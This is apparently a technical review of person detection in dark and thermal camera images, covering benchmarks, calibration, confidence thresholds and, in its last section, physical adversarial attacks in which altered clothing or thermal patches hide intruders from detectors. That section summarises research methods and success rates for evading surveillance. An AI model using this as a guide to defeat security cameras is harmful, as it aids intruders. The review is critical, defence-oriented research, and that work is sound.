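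The extra training hardly helped with real darkness. On the VisDrone night images, YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people instead of 2. Artificial darkness may be too different from real darkness. Or darkness may not have been the main problem in those pictures, in which case no amount of training on dark SARD images would help much. The missing daytime control would help decide between these explanations.

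### Do boxes disappear or drift?

A misplaced box still gives the operator something to look at. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested whether boxes shift or disappear when the picture is degraded. For each person a detector found in both the clear and the degraded picture, they measured the overlap between the two boxes.

For YOLOv11 on SARD, average overlap stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 in every condition where any boxes remained, although recall ranged from 89% to almost zero. In low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 at the first level to 8 and then to none. The clearest exception was motion blur on HERIDAL, where the 34 people YOLOv11 still found at the mildest level had an average overlap of only 0.62.

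This measure excludes any box whose overlap with the true box falls below 0.5, because such a box counts as a miss. But if detectors usually lost people because their boxes drifted, many of the remaining boxes should be close to that limit, and an average overlap of 0.78 or more makes this unlikely. The released results include counts of false detections in the dark, which would be a more direct test because every box that had drifted off its person would be among them.

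The darkened pictures might not look faulty to an operator either. In a sample of 20 HERIDAL images, average brightness at the darkest level was still about 12% of full scale, which is dim but may not be dark enough to trigger a camera's "too dark" alarm.

### Measuring darkness in electrons

A loss in stops measures only how much darker a picture is than the original. AegisBench cannot give absolute light levels because its source images are ordinary picture files, which do not record how many electrons each pixel collected. Pais and colleagues solved this by starting from RAW images, the sensor's unprocessed recordings.

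In a RAW image, the value of a pixel is roughly

*y* = *g* *x* + *b*

where *x* is the number of electrons, *g* is the gain and *b* is a constant that the camera adds, called the black level. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and the black level is 500. A pixel value of 1,000 then stands for 1,000 electrons. To simulate a darker scene, the software reduces the electron count to, say, 43, adds the noise that belongs to that level, and converts the result back. With the old gain, the new pixel value is about 522, barely above black. If the gain rises in proportion to the lost light, the value is again close to 1,000, but with much more noise.

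Pais and colleagues first tested a detector on real photographs from AODRaw, a dataset with many traffic scenes in both good and poor light. The detector had been trained on other photographs from the same dataset. They grouped people by the average number of electrons per pixel inside their bounding boxes. The detector did about as well in the dark as in the light, with an mAP of 0.32 for people at 3 to 34 electrons per pixel and 0.28 for those above about 5,000.

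They doubted this result because the dataset contains so few very dark examples. They write that fewer than 100 people have an average below 100 electrons, but this cannot be right as stated, because their results list about 500 correct detections in each of three groups below 96 electrons. Still, the darkest group is too broad to be informative. It covers an elevenfold range, from 3 to 34 electrons, and if most of the people in it are near the top of that range, a complete failure at 5 electrons would hardly affect the group's average.

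Pais and colleagues filled this gap with artificial darkening. In their gain experiment, described in the previous section, the detector failed completely at about 3 electrons only when the gain stayed unchanged. This fits the flat result on real photographs, because a camera on automatic settings also raises its gain at night.

They then checked the artificial images against real ones. They paired well-lit people with people of similar size in dark photographs, darkened the well-lit ones to the same electron count, and compared the detector's scores. Over three rounds with 500 people each, the results were:

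| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real dark photographs | 0.30 |
| Darkened, with matching noise and gain | 0.31 |
| Darkened, with matching gain but no added noise | 0.33 |
| Darkened, with neither | 0.26 |

Artificially darkened images came closest to the real photographs when the darkening included realistic noise and gain. Without the added noise the test was slightly too easy, and without the gain it was too hard. The agreement was weaker when a hit required a more exact box. At a required overlap of 0.75, the score was 0.29 for artificial images and 0.24 for real ones, although the uncertainty was large. Pais and colleagues suggest that annotators may have drawn less accurate boxes in the dark photographs.

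AegisBench removes light without raising the gain, so its tests resemble a camera stuck on its daytime settings. A working camera would probably give the detector a brighter picture. The detector from Pais and colleagues, on the other hand, had dark photographs in its training data, and most of the people in its images appeared larger. Neither study therefore gives a recall figure that a buyer could apply to a security camera.

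### Why scores on ExDark are so much higher

Published mAP scores on ExDark vary widely. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the highest scores cited here, about 0.80, in *Towards Perfection*. They trained the YOLOv7 detector on 5,896 ExDark images after brightening them with software. In *You Only Look Around*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two detectors trained on COCO and trained them further on 3,000 ExDark images. Morawski and colleagues used a detector with no extra training on dark images.

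| Study | Extra training on dark images | Test images | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 5,896 brightened ExDark photographs | ExDark, brightened | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Hong and colleagues | 3,000 ExDark photographs | ExDark | 0.71 and 0.73 |
| Morawski and colleagues | None | ExDark | 0.40 |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | Darkened drone images | SARD, −4.47 stops | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | None | SARD, −4.47 stops | 0.00 |

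Training data clearly matters. Detectors trained on ExDark images scored much higher on ExDark than the one that was not, and dark training images also raised scores on SARD. But part of the difference on ExDark comes from the scoring rules. Morawski and colleagues appear to average over strict overlap requirements, as mAP often does, while Hong and colleagues require an overlap of only 0.5. On another dataset, the detector that Morawski and colleagues used scored 0.38 under the strict rule and 0.56 under the lenient one.

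Object size is another reason. People usually take photographs to show something, and Loh and Chan found that noise and poor contrast, rather than small objects, caused the detection failures on ExDark. In HERIDAL, nearly every person's box measures between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels in a 4,000 by 3,000 image, so even the largest of these boxes covers less than 0.1% of the picture. The detectors found at least 74% of these people in clear images, so small size alone did not prevent detection. But it left fewer pixels over which to average the noise when the light fell.

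The pictures also differ in how dark they are. An ExDark scene may have less light than a drone scene at dusk, but the camera or photographer has usually set the exposure and gain so that something is visible. People are unlikely to upload pictures that came out black to a photo-sharing site, and annotators could not have labelled them. AegisBench darkens every picture by the same factor, whether or not anything remains visible.

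Nobody has separated these causes in one experiment. That would require training the same detector on the same images while varying only the size of the people or only the gain. In images from a fixed camera that covers a large yard, distant figures are more like those in the drone images, but the automatic exposure is more like ExDark's. A high ExDark score and the zero from AegisBench are therefore both weak evidence of whether a detector will find somebody at the far end of the yard.

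### Does brightening the picture help?

Many products and research systems brighten a dark picture before the detector receives it. A common approach treats the picture as a product of two parts,

*I* = *L* × *R*

where *L* is the light that falls on each point and *R* is the share of it that the surface reflects. The software estimates both parts, adjusts them and multiplies them together again. The difficulty is that many pairs give the same picture. A pixel value of 0.04 can come from a pale wall that reflects 80% of a light level of 0.05, or from a dark coat that reflects 8% of a light level of 0.5. The software has to guess, based on what pictures usually look like. Cao and colleagues found that existing programs often leave shadows in *R* and surface texture in *L*, which leads to wrong colours and lost detail, and they designed a network in which each part corrects the other.

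The most recent results here from software made for brightening come from a comparison of ten programs on ExDark. The mAP of the resulting detectors ranged only from 0.793 to 0.813, and scores for people ranged from 0.820 to 0.845. The comparison did not include a detector trained and tested on the original dark pictures, so it doesn't show whether any of the programs improved detection.

Hong and colleagues tested two detectors on ExDark with and without brightening. The older one, YOLOv3, had an mAP of 0.710 without brightening. When they trained and tested it on images brightened by three different programs, its mAP fell to between 0.685 and 0.694. The other detector, TOOD, had an mAP of 0.725 without brightening, and brightening changed it by no more than 0.01 in either direction.

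The effect was sometimes larger on a set of dark street scenes with labelled faces, where two of the three programs lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 0.60 to 0.49. Hong and colleagues argue that such programs are designed to please human viewers rather than to help a detector. Their method adds features that depend little on the lighting, such as differences between neighbouring pixels, and learns them together with the detector. It raised mAP on ExDark to 0.727 for YOLOv3 and 0.752 for TOOD.

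Brightening can help more when the detector has no extra training on dark pictures. Morawski and colleagues tested this on LOD, a dataset that pairs dark pictures with well-lit versions. Brightening the dark pictures with their own software raised the detector's mAP from 0.378 to 0.471, a little over two fifths of the way to the 0.594 it reached on the well-lit versions. On ExDark, the same software made almost no difference (0.403 before and 0.399 after), and a simple method that spreads out the brightness values lowered mAP to 0.333.

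The 2026 experiment by Pais and colleagues fits this pattern. Higher gain helped greatly when the picture was much darker than those in the detector's training data. If the camera has already brightened the picture, further processing has less room to help and can amplify noise or remove detail. A detector trained on dark pictures has also learned to handle some of the darkness. At a real site, the first check should therefore be whether the camera's exposure and gain are working properly. Extra brightening software is worth adding only if it improves detection on that camera's own night pictures.

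### What a test report should contain

Because results depend so much on these conditions, a single accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer. Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose that reports on search-and-rescue detectors contain at least five items:

1. Recall for each condition, such as night, smoke or rain, at the one threshold the system will use.
2. A score that does not depend on the threshold, so that readers can tell missing boxes from boxes with low confidence.
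3. The size of the images and of the people in them, in pixels, for effects such as blur and rain.
4. Precision as well as recall. The strongest glare on SARD raised Faster R-CNN's false detections from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%.
5. For any improvement, its effect on all the other conditions and on real images.

The fifth item would have revealed the problem with training on darkened images, which improved results on the artificial test but made almost no difference on the real one. The list also works for fixed cameras, but it would be more useful if it included the camera's exposure and gain, since a change in gain alone can determine whether a detector finds anybody, and separate results for colour and near-infrared pictures. The benchmarks described here used neither fixed security cameras nor near-infrared lamps, so a buyer should ask the supplier for recall measured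 with the same camera model and lamps, and with people at the distances that matter on the site.

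## Calibration studies: whether confidence scores warn of missed people

Researchers can count the people a detector misses in a benchmark because annotators have marked where everybody is. Images from a working camera have no such labels, but the detector gives each box it returns a confidence score. If the scores fell whenever the detector began to miss people, an operator could use them as a warning.

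To warn of missed people, a detector's confidence scores would have to be well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of boxes that are correct. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7, seven of which are correct. In one vehicle study, three detectors came close to this standard at night but still missed more than 60% of the people.

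### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers first group the boxes by score, for example from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each group, they take the difference between the mean score and the share of correct boxes. They then average these differences, giving more weight to groups with more boxes:

error = Σ (*n*<sub>j</sub> / *N*) × |*s*<sub>j</sub> − *a*<sub>j</sub>|

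Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of boxes in group *j*, *N* the total number of boxes, *s*<sub>j</sub> the group's mean score and *a*<sub>j</sub> its share of correct boxes. Suppose a detector returns 40 boxes with a mean score of 0.9, of which 32 are correct, and 60 boxes with a mean score of 0.4, of which 21 are correct. The shares of correct boxes are 0.80 and 0.35, which differ from the mean scores by 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.07.

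Opposite calibration errors within a group of boxes can cancel out. If boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct 80% of the time by day and 40% at night, and three quarters of them come from daytime images, then 70% are correct overall and the measured calibration error is zero. Calibration error therefore needs to be calculated separately for night images. Kuppers (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, found that calibration error depended strongly on where in the image a detector placed its box.

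The usual overlap requirement of 0.5 causes a further problem for distant figures. A box one pixel too far right and one pixel too low has an overlap of 0.91 for a person 30 pixels wide and 80 high, but only 0.41 for a person 3 pixels wide and 8 high. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that overlap is unsuitable for such small targets and replaces it with a measure that accounts for their size.

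### Why missed people do not count

Suppose 100 people are present and a detector returns 10 boxes, each with a score of 0.9. Nine of the boxes are correct, so the share of correct boxes matches the score and the calibration error is zero. But the detector has found only 9 of the 100 people, a recall of 9%. The other 91 have no box and therefore no score, so the calibration error does not count them.

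A much better detector could also have a calibration error of zero, for example if it returned 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 and 90 were correct. Its recall would be 90%. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, therefore combine calibration with a second measure, the localisation-recall-precision error. This is the sum of the false boxes, the missed objects and the placement errors of the correct boxes, divided by the total number of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. With perfectly placed boxes, it would be 0.18 for the better detector and 0.91 for the one that found nine people.

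Calibration error also depends on which boxes researchers include. Kuzucu and colleagues found that one detector had the worst calibration of five when they discarded boxes scoring below 0.30, but the best when the cutoff was 0.70. Including many boxes with very low scores can make a detector look better calibrated than it is. If 10 boxes have a score of 0.9 and only 5 are correct, the error is 0.4. Adding 990 wrong boxes with a score of zero reduces the error to 0.004, although the scores of the original 10 are just as misleading. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) demonstrated this effect in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* by adding dummy boxes to a detector's output.

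### Calibration and missed people at night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both calibration error and recall at night. They trained five detectors on 12,424 street images taken on clear days, then tested them on other clear-day images and on a second collection of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The night set had 487 images with 829 people.

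| Detector | People found, clear day | People found, night | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 44.6% | 25.1% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 54.4% | 31.7% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 55.2% | 36.2% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.2% | 39.0% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 55.0% | 31.0% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

Low calibration error coincided with many misses. All three YOLO models had a lower calibration error at night than by day, although their recall fell by 19 to 23 percentage points. YOLOv8n had the lowest error and missed the most people, about three in four. YOLOv8m and DETR found almost the same share of people at night, but DETR's calibration error was about 40 times as high.

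The precision figures help explain this. Between 69% and 75% of the YOLO models' person boxes were correct on clear days, and between 73% and 78% were correct at night. Boxes were about as reliable at night as on clear days, but the models detected far fewer people.

DETR's calibration error did not follow recall closely enough to give an operator a reliable warning of missed people. In fog, DETR found 53% of people, almost as many as on clear days, yet its error rose two thirds as much as it did at night. Faster R-CNN had a higher error in rain than at night, although it found 48% of people in rain and only 39% at night.

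DETR's calibration error shows that its confidence scores were much too high. Its precision and recall imply that only about one in five of its night boxes was correct. If Mahin and colleagues measured calibration on the same boxes, the average score must have been close to 0.8. An operator who trusted those scores would have followed up many false alarms.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The calibration figures cover cars, buses and trucks as well as people, and cars made up 69% of the labelled objects at night. Mahin and colleagues do not state the lowest score at which they included a box, so large numbers of boxes with scores near zero may have made the YOLO models look better calibrated. Faster R-CNN found about 23 more people at night than YOLO11m, but it also returned roughly 700 false person boxes, compared with YOLO11m's 100.

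The day and night images also came from different collections, which could account for some of the lost recall but is unlikely to explain most of it. The fog and snow images came from the same collection as the night images, yet mAP50 for people fell by 1% to 13% on them, compared with 35% to 49% at night.

### Thresholds from familiar data

Even if scores cannot reveal the misses, a lower confidence threshold might prevent some of them. Oksuz and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced misses, false boxes and placement errors was about 0.30 for one detector and 0.70 for another. They chose thresholds using images similar to the training data and then kept them for unfamiliar images, just as an installer might set up a camera by day and leave it running at night.

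In their driving test, the localisation-recall-precision error of Faster R-CNN rose from 54% on familiar images to 73% on images from another collection. With added fog, blur, noise and other faults, it reached 83%. Between the last two tests, calibration error fell from 9.5% to 7.2%, so the scores seemed slightly more reliable while detection became much worse. (The detector could reject the most heavily degraded images, which may have helped its calibration. In a similar test on everyday objects, calibration error rose slightly.)

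Most of the mistakes were misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, report from the same work that Faster R-CNN missed 58% of objects in the second collection, while 13% of its boxes were wrong. A box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as correct, so badly placed boxes cannot account for many of the misses.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested whether correcting the scores would help. They used isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to learn how to convert each score into a more accurate one without reversing the order of the boxes. On street scenes with artificial fog, this cut calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the localisation-recall-precision error stayed at about 69%, compared with 57% in clear weather. Correcting the scores could not add boxes for objects the detector had missed.

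They also found that thresholds and score corrections do not transfer well between collections. The localisation-recall-precision error was 3 to 4 percentage points higher when these settings were chosen on a different collection than when they were chosen on matching images.

### Lowering the threshold at night

Taylor and colleagues instead choose a separate threshold for each condition, such as fog or a clear night. They take labelled images from that condition and calculate the average share of objects missed per image, *R*, at every possible threshold. They then select the highest threshold for which

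*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *n* is the number of images and *α* is the share of misses they are willing to accept. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the average on those images must be no higher than 19.2%. The small margin allows for the limited number of examples. If new images resemble the labelled ones, the expected share of misses will stay within the limit. That condition may fail if, for example, all the labelled nights were dry and it starts to rain.

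YOLOv8x missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night when it used a confidence threshold chosen on clear days. Lower thresholds set separately for night reduced this to 20%, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. On a separate set of traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow or sand, keeping misses to the same 20% produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

By a rough estimate, the lower threshold finds only one or two more objects per image in return for dozens of false alarms. This assumes that Taylor and colleagues' night images contain about 13 labelled objects each, as do the clear-day test images that Mahin and colleagues used from the same collection. On a camera that analyses five images a second, 43 false alarms per image would be about 770,000 an hour. A security camera would probably do better, because an empty yard has fewer things to mistake for a person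 or vehicle than a city street, but nobody has measured by how much.

Some objects cannot be recovered at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, and 11% to 18% of objects still had no matching box, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit on missed objects. AegisBench's darkest images are a more extreme case. Their mAP50 was close to zero, so lowering the threshold could have recovered almost nothing.

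*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors under domain shift, explains this limit. If the first stage of a detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes no region where a person is standing, no improvement to the second stage can make the detector find that person. The survey therefore treats recall and calibration as separate requirements.

Taylor and colleagues also propose setting the threshold by how an operator weighs false alarms against misses. Let *λ* be the number of false alarms the operator would accept to avoid one miss, and *p* the probability that a box is real. Keeping the box adds 1 − *p* false alarms on average, while discarding it adds *p* misses, which the operator considers as bad as *λp* false alarms. The box is therefore worth keeping when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *λ*). An operator who would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one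 miss should keep every box with a probability of 1% or more.

With the cost fixed in this way, separate thresholds for each weather condition brought no clear gain, as total cost was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Night thresholds are therefore mainly useful at a site that sets a maximum miss rate and can handle the extra alarms. They would be easier to use there than in a vehicle, because a near-infrared camera's software controls the switch to night mode and could change the threshold at the same moment. The site would still need labelled night images from its own cameras.

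### Thermal images

Giving a detector more information about the scene does not necessarily make its confidence scores more reliable. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied thermal detectors that use the measured temperature difference between a possible person and the surroundings. Most systems discard the temperature measurements when they convert the thermal image to shades of grey.

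With the true temperature differences, mAP was 0.022 higher than with an imitation based on grey levels. But expected calibration error was 0.142 with the true differences, compared with about 0.05 when Zhang and colleagues shuffled them among targets or removed their absolute scale. A standard correction that rescales all scores removed most of the error linked to scale, but not the error linked to matching each difference with its own target.

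Random values raised mAP by a further 0.034, so the small gain in mAP does not show that the temperatures helped the detector find people. The experiment shows that detection and calibration can move in different directions, because a detector with a higher mAP had less reliable scores. Similarly, the YOLO models had lower calibration error at night while they missed more people.

### Doubtful boxes and absent people

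An operator can still use calibrated scores to estimate how many people the detector missed, provided that it gave those people a box. Suppose 100 people pass a camera. The detector gives 60 of them a box above the threshold, 25 a box below it, and 15 no box at all. If the system discarded 250 boxes with an average probability of 10%, about 25 of them should contain people. A site that stores its discarded boxes could therefore make this estimate without any labels, but the estimate would leave out the 15 people who got no box.

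An estimate based on confidence scores is only as good as their calibration in the conditions at the time. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate how likely each box was to be real, and it worked well on images like those in its training data. But in fog, about 17% of the boxes with a predicted probability near 9% were real, so a count based on the predictions would have been about half the true number.

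Oksuz and colleagues tried to judge each image as a whole by the scores of its three most confident boxes, rejecting it as unfamiliar if even those scores were low. This worked well for images that contained none of the objects the detector had learned to find, and accuracy fell as the images became more uncertain. However, they chose the cut-off for rejection by blacking out the objects in ordinary images and treating the results as images to reject. An empty yard on a security camera would also give low scores, and the method would have no clear way to tell it from a yard where the detector had missed an intruder. Learned failure predictors are designed to make that distinction using information beyond the final scores.

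## Attack experiments on near-infrared and thermal cameras

Darkness lowers the confidence score a detector gives a person, and an intruder can also try to lower it deliberately. Researchers have tested this by changing how a person's clothing appears to a near-infrared or thermal camera. In two small physical tests, both at short range against a single detector, the altered clothing hid the wearer in about nine out of ten pictures. In simulations, random changes to a person's appearance also hid many people, so part of the effect comes from detectors performing poorly on anything unfamiliar.

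### What the attacker knows and can change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what they know and what they can change. In these experiments, the attacker wants to cross the camera's view without causing an alarm. They can change their own appearance but cannot touch the camera, its software or its network. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a hiding attack. An appearing attack instead makes the detector report an object that isn't there, which gives a guard something to check.

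A white-box attacker has the detector itself, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each change to a picture would affect its confidence score. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the results. The near-infrared and thermal studies below both used black-box attacks, but somebody outside a fenced yard usually cannot even submit thousands of pictures to the site's detector and read its scores. They would have to develop the attack on another detector and hope it also worked on the site's.

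The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) classifies attacks by whether the system judges single frames or follows people over time, which sensors it uses, what the attacker wears or carries, and what kind of failure the attacker wants to cause. An earlier survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), also covers attacks on identification, tracking and action recognition. Hiding from the detector is the most basic of these attacks, because the later steps usually have nothing to work with if the detector returns no box.

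### Lowering the average score

An attack that works in only one pose is of little use to somebody who has to walk across a yard. Researchers therefore look for a single change that lowers the person's score on average over many poses, viewing angles and backgrounds:

minimise over *δ*: E[*s*(*t*(*A*(*x*, *δ*)))]

Here *δ* is the change to the person's appearance, and *A*(*x*, *δ*) is the picture *x* with that change applied. The function *t* adds a random variation, such as a different distance, a fold in the clothing or more sensor noise. The detector's score for the person is *s*, and E is the average over all pictures and variations.

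Suppose one change lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 when the person faces the camera but has no effect in nine other poses, so the average score is 0.82. Another change lowers the score to 0.4 in all ten poses. Its average is 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 it hides the person every time.

An attack can produce a low average score and still fail in many poses. If the score is zero in half the poses and 0.9 in the other half, the average is 0.45, but the detector still finds the person half the time.

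### Why a successful attack is silent

The attacker only needs to lower the score to just below the operating threshold to make the output the same as for an empty scene.

The camera's own checks are unlikely to help, because a bad picture may trigger a "too dark" or "too blurry" event, but here the picture can be sharp and well exposed. The detector also keeps working for everybody else. When Niu and colleagues photographed people together, the detector found a person in ordinary clothes and missed the one in altered clothing. A guard who tests the camera by walking past it would therefore set off the alarm as usual, even if the next person could avoid it.

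### Attack success rate and its baselines

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of people detected without the attack whom the detector misses with it:

success rate = 1 − *N*<sub>a</sub> / *N*<sub>0</sub>

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of people detected without the attack and *N*<sub>a</sub> the number detected with it. If a detector finds 200 people without the attack and 50 with it, the success rate is 75%.

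An attack's success rate excludes people the detector would have missed anyway. If a detector finds only 40 of 100 people at night, an attack with a 75% success rate reduces this to 10. The attack caused 30 of the 90 misses, and the other 60 would have happened without it. A site with poor recall at night should probably fix that before working on defenses against attacks.

The success rate also depends on the threshold. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the detection score falls below 0.5. A person who scores 0.45 therefore counts as hidden, although a site with a threshold of 0.3 would still receive an alarm.

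A high success rate may have little to do with the design of the attack. Any large change to a person's appearance can confuse a detector, and covering part of the body removes information that the detector needs. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers need to compare the attack with a baseline, such as a random change of the same size.

### The near-infrared study

Niu and colleagues believe theirs was the first attack on whole-body detection in near-infrared images. Earlier near-infrared work had tried to hide faces. The attack uses the loss of clothing patterns in near-infrared light and the position of the cameras' lamps beside the lens.

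They began with a simulation that placed computer-generated bodies in many poses on real night-time backgrounds. A search program tried different changes to the bodies' appearance and kept those that lowered the average score most. They ran the search against the standard YOLOv5 and a version they had tuned on near-infrared video.

The table shows the share of detections that each kind of change removed:

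| Change to the simulated person | Tuned detector | Standard detector |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, first version | 76% | 1% |
| Uniform, second version | 58% | 23% |
| Random | 80% | 13% |
| Optimised, with limits on what can be altered | 93% | 47% |
| Optimised, with fewer limits | 94% | 56% |

The tuned detector missed almost everyone when the changes were optimised, but it also missed 80% of people when the changes were random. Much of its weakness was therefore to any unfamiliar appearance. Optimisation still cut the share of people it detected from 20% to 6%. Against the standard detector, random changes hid only 13% of people, so most of the 56% was due to optimisation.

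Niu and colleagues conclude that training on near-infrared images makes a detector easier to fool because clothes look so similar in those images. They may be right, but the small number of people in their tuning data could also explain the result. They used 13,000 video frames, 1,000 of each of 13 people. A detector tuned on so few people may well fail on anybody who looks different, whatever kind of light the camera uses. Tuning a second detector on the same number of frames from several hundred people would help to separate the two explanations.

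The simulation also had no figures in ordinary clothes for comparison. The standard detector missed only 1% of people in one of the uniform versions, so it could recognise the computer-generated figures. The tuned detector did badly on every version, and the figures themselves may have caused some of its failures.

For the physical test, Niu and colleagues altered real clothing and photographed the wearer from all sides and in different poses. They tested only the standard detector:

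| Distance | Found in ordinary clothes | Hidden by a uniform change | Hidden by the optimised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 m | 99% | 34% | 91% |
| 5 m | 96% | 28% | 96% |
| Average | 98% | 32% | 88% |

This is good evidence that the attack works on a real camera, because the detector found almost everybody in ordinary clothes and the uniform change hid far fewer people than the optimised one. However, the physical test had no random control. Niu and colleagues also do not say how many pictures they took, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

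They argue that the attack is relevant to real surveillance because it worked better at 5 metres than at 3, and surveillance cameras are usually further away than that. But the three distances tested span only two metres. The detector's average confidence score without any attack was also lower at 5 metres (0.72) than at 3 metres (0.89), which may explain part of the attack's greater success at 5 metres.

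### The thermal study

Hu and colleagues attacked thermal detectors with worn patches that change how parts of the body appear in thermal images. Most earlier thermal attacks were designed for a particular person, pose or picture. An intruder cannot switch patches for each new pose, so Hu and colleagues looked for one design that works for everybody.

Nine detectors were trained on the same collection of thermal street images and tested in simulation on five datasets. On average, the attack hid between 53% and 78% of people, depending on the dataset, and individual results ranged from 13% to 97%. A detector's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its resistance to the attack. On the dataset used for training, all nine detectors had an average precision of 88% to 93% without an attack, but the attack hid 90% of people from Faster R-CNN and only 20% from DETR, a transformer.

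Under attack, the transformer DETR still missed 62% of the people it would otherwise have found in a collection of low-light night scenes. The training data excluded anyone less than 120 pixels tall, so the detectors learned mainly from people fairly close to the camera.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know which detector the site uses. They developed the attack against YOLOv3 and applied it unchanged to the other detectors. It hid 60% of people from Faster R-CNN and 14% from DETR. These figures probably overstate how well the attack transfers. The 60% is 59 of 98 people, and the attack also appears to have hidden 98 people from YOLOv3. If Hu and colleagues counted only those 98, the rate among everyone tested is likely to be lower.

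In the physical test, Hu and colleagues took 232 pictures at seven distances and again used only YOLOv3. They report an overall success rate of 92.59%. The attack succeeded every time from 4.8 to 6 metres, but the rate fell to 85% at 8.4 metres. The rates for the seven distances average about 95%, so the overall figure does not follow from them. The difference is small, but they do not explain it.

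Each rate is also based on few pictures. The figure for 8.4 metres matches 29 successes out of 34. If the pictures were independent trials, the true rate could lie between about 70% and 94%. Pictures of the same person in the same clothes are not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger.

The lack of a physical baseline is a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues report no pictures of the same person at the same distances without the patches, or with plain patches of the same size. YOLOv3 might have missed the person in some of the pictures anyway, and plain patches might have hidden the person in many of the others.

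In the simulations, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with the best of many random designs and 62% of the time with the optimised design. This comparison shows only that the search method made little difference. It doesn't show how well a single random design would work, because the best of many is a much stronger attack.

In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) provide a better baseline, a patch of random noise, for an earlier thermal attack that was also designed to be wearable. In simulation, the attack lowered a standard detector's average precision from 0.92 to 0.36, while the random noise lowered it to 0.64. Covering part of the body thus caused about half the loss.

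In *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, Kim, Yu and Ro hid people from a detector that combines visible and thermal images, so adding a second kind of camera does not rule out an attack.

### From single pictures to an intrusion

In both studies, the physical attack worked better than the simulated one against the same detector. Niu and colleagues suppressed 88% of detections in real pictures and at most 56% in simulation, while Hu and colleagues suppressed 93% and 62%. Researchers usually expect the opposite, and Strack and colleagues treat simulated results as an upper limit because real light, movement and materials weaken an attack. The simulations included many bodies, poses and backgrounds, while the physical tests used a narrow range of distances, so the physical tests were probably easier for the attacker than a typical intrusion.

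The clearest gap in these experiments is distance, because neither physical test went beyond 8.4 metres and a camera that covers a yard may need to find people at 20 or 50 metres. The near-infrared attack became more successful with distance, while the thermal attack became less successful. Zheng and colleagues also found that printed patches became less effective with distance in visible-light photographs taken at up to 9 metres. None of these trends can safely be extrapolated to 30 metres, where an unaltered person is also harder to detect.

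An intruder also has to stay hidden for a whole visit, so the outcome again depends on how similar the frames are. Over 50 frames, an attack with an independent 88% chance of hiding the person in each frame would almost always fail. If the attack worked perfectly for 88% of intruders and not at all for the others, only 12% would cause an alarm. The published success rates fit either case. Filming complete walks through the scene, with the site's alarm rules switched on, would distinguish between them.

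Dela Cruz and colleagues also discuss tracking software, which links detections of the same person over time. A tracker may keep following a person through a few missed frames, so a brief detection failure has little effect. But an attack that makes the tracker lose people or mistake one for another could cause problems even if the detector finds them in most frames.

The tests also involved volunteers and publicly available detectors. A volunteer can stand where the researcher asks and straighten the clothing between pictures, while an intruder may have to climb a fence in the rain. Commercial products may be easier or harder to fool because they may use different training data and thresholds. A determined attacker might also do better than the researchers by rehearsing with the product used at the site. Small trials can prove that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed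 at a real site or how many intruders would try it.

### Training against attacks

If unfamiliar appearances are a large part of the problem, a detector should improve when its training includes more of them. Strack and colleagues tested this on thermal images. They added patches of random size, position and texture to the training pictures. In one version, they also taught the detector to report the patches as a separate class of object, so that it returned boxes for both people and patches. The table shows average precision in simulation:

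| Training | No attack | Random noise | Wearable attack | Stronger attack, simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Random patches | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Random patches as a separate class | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The detector's training included random noise but not the other two attacks, so its gains against those two are encouraging, especially since accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. Training on optimised patches instead took five times as long and gave similar results.

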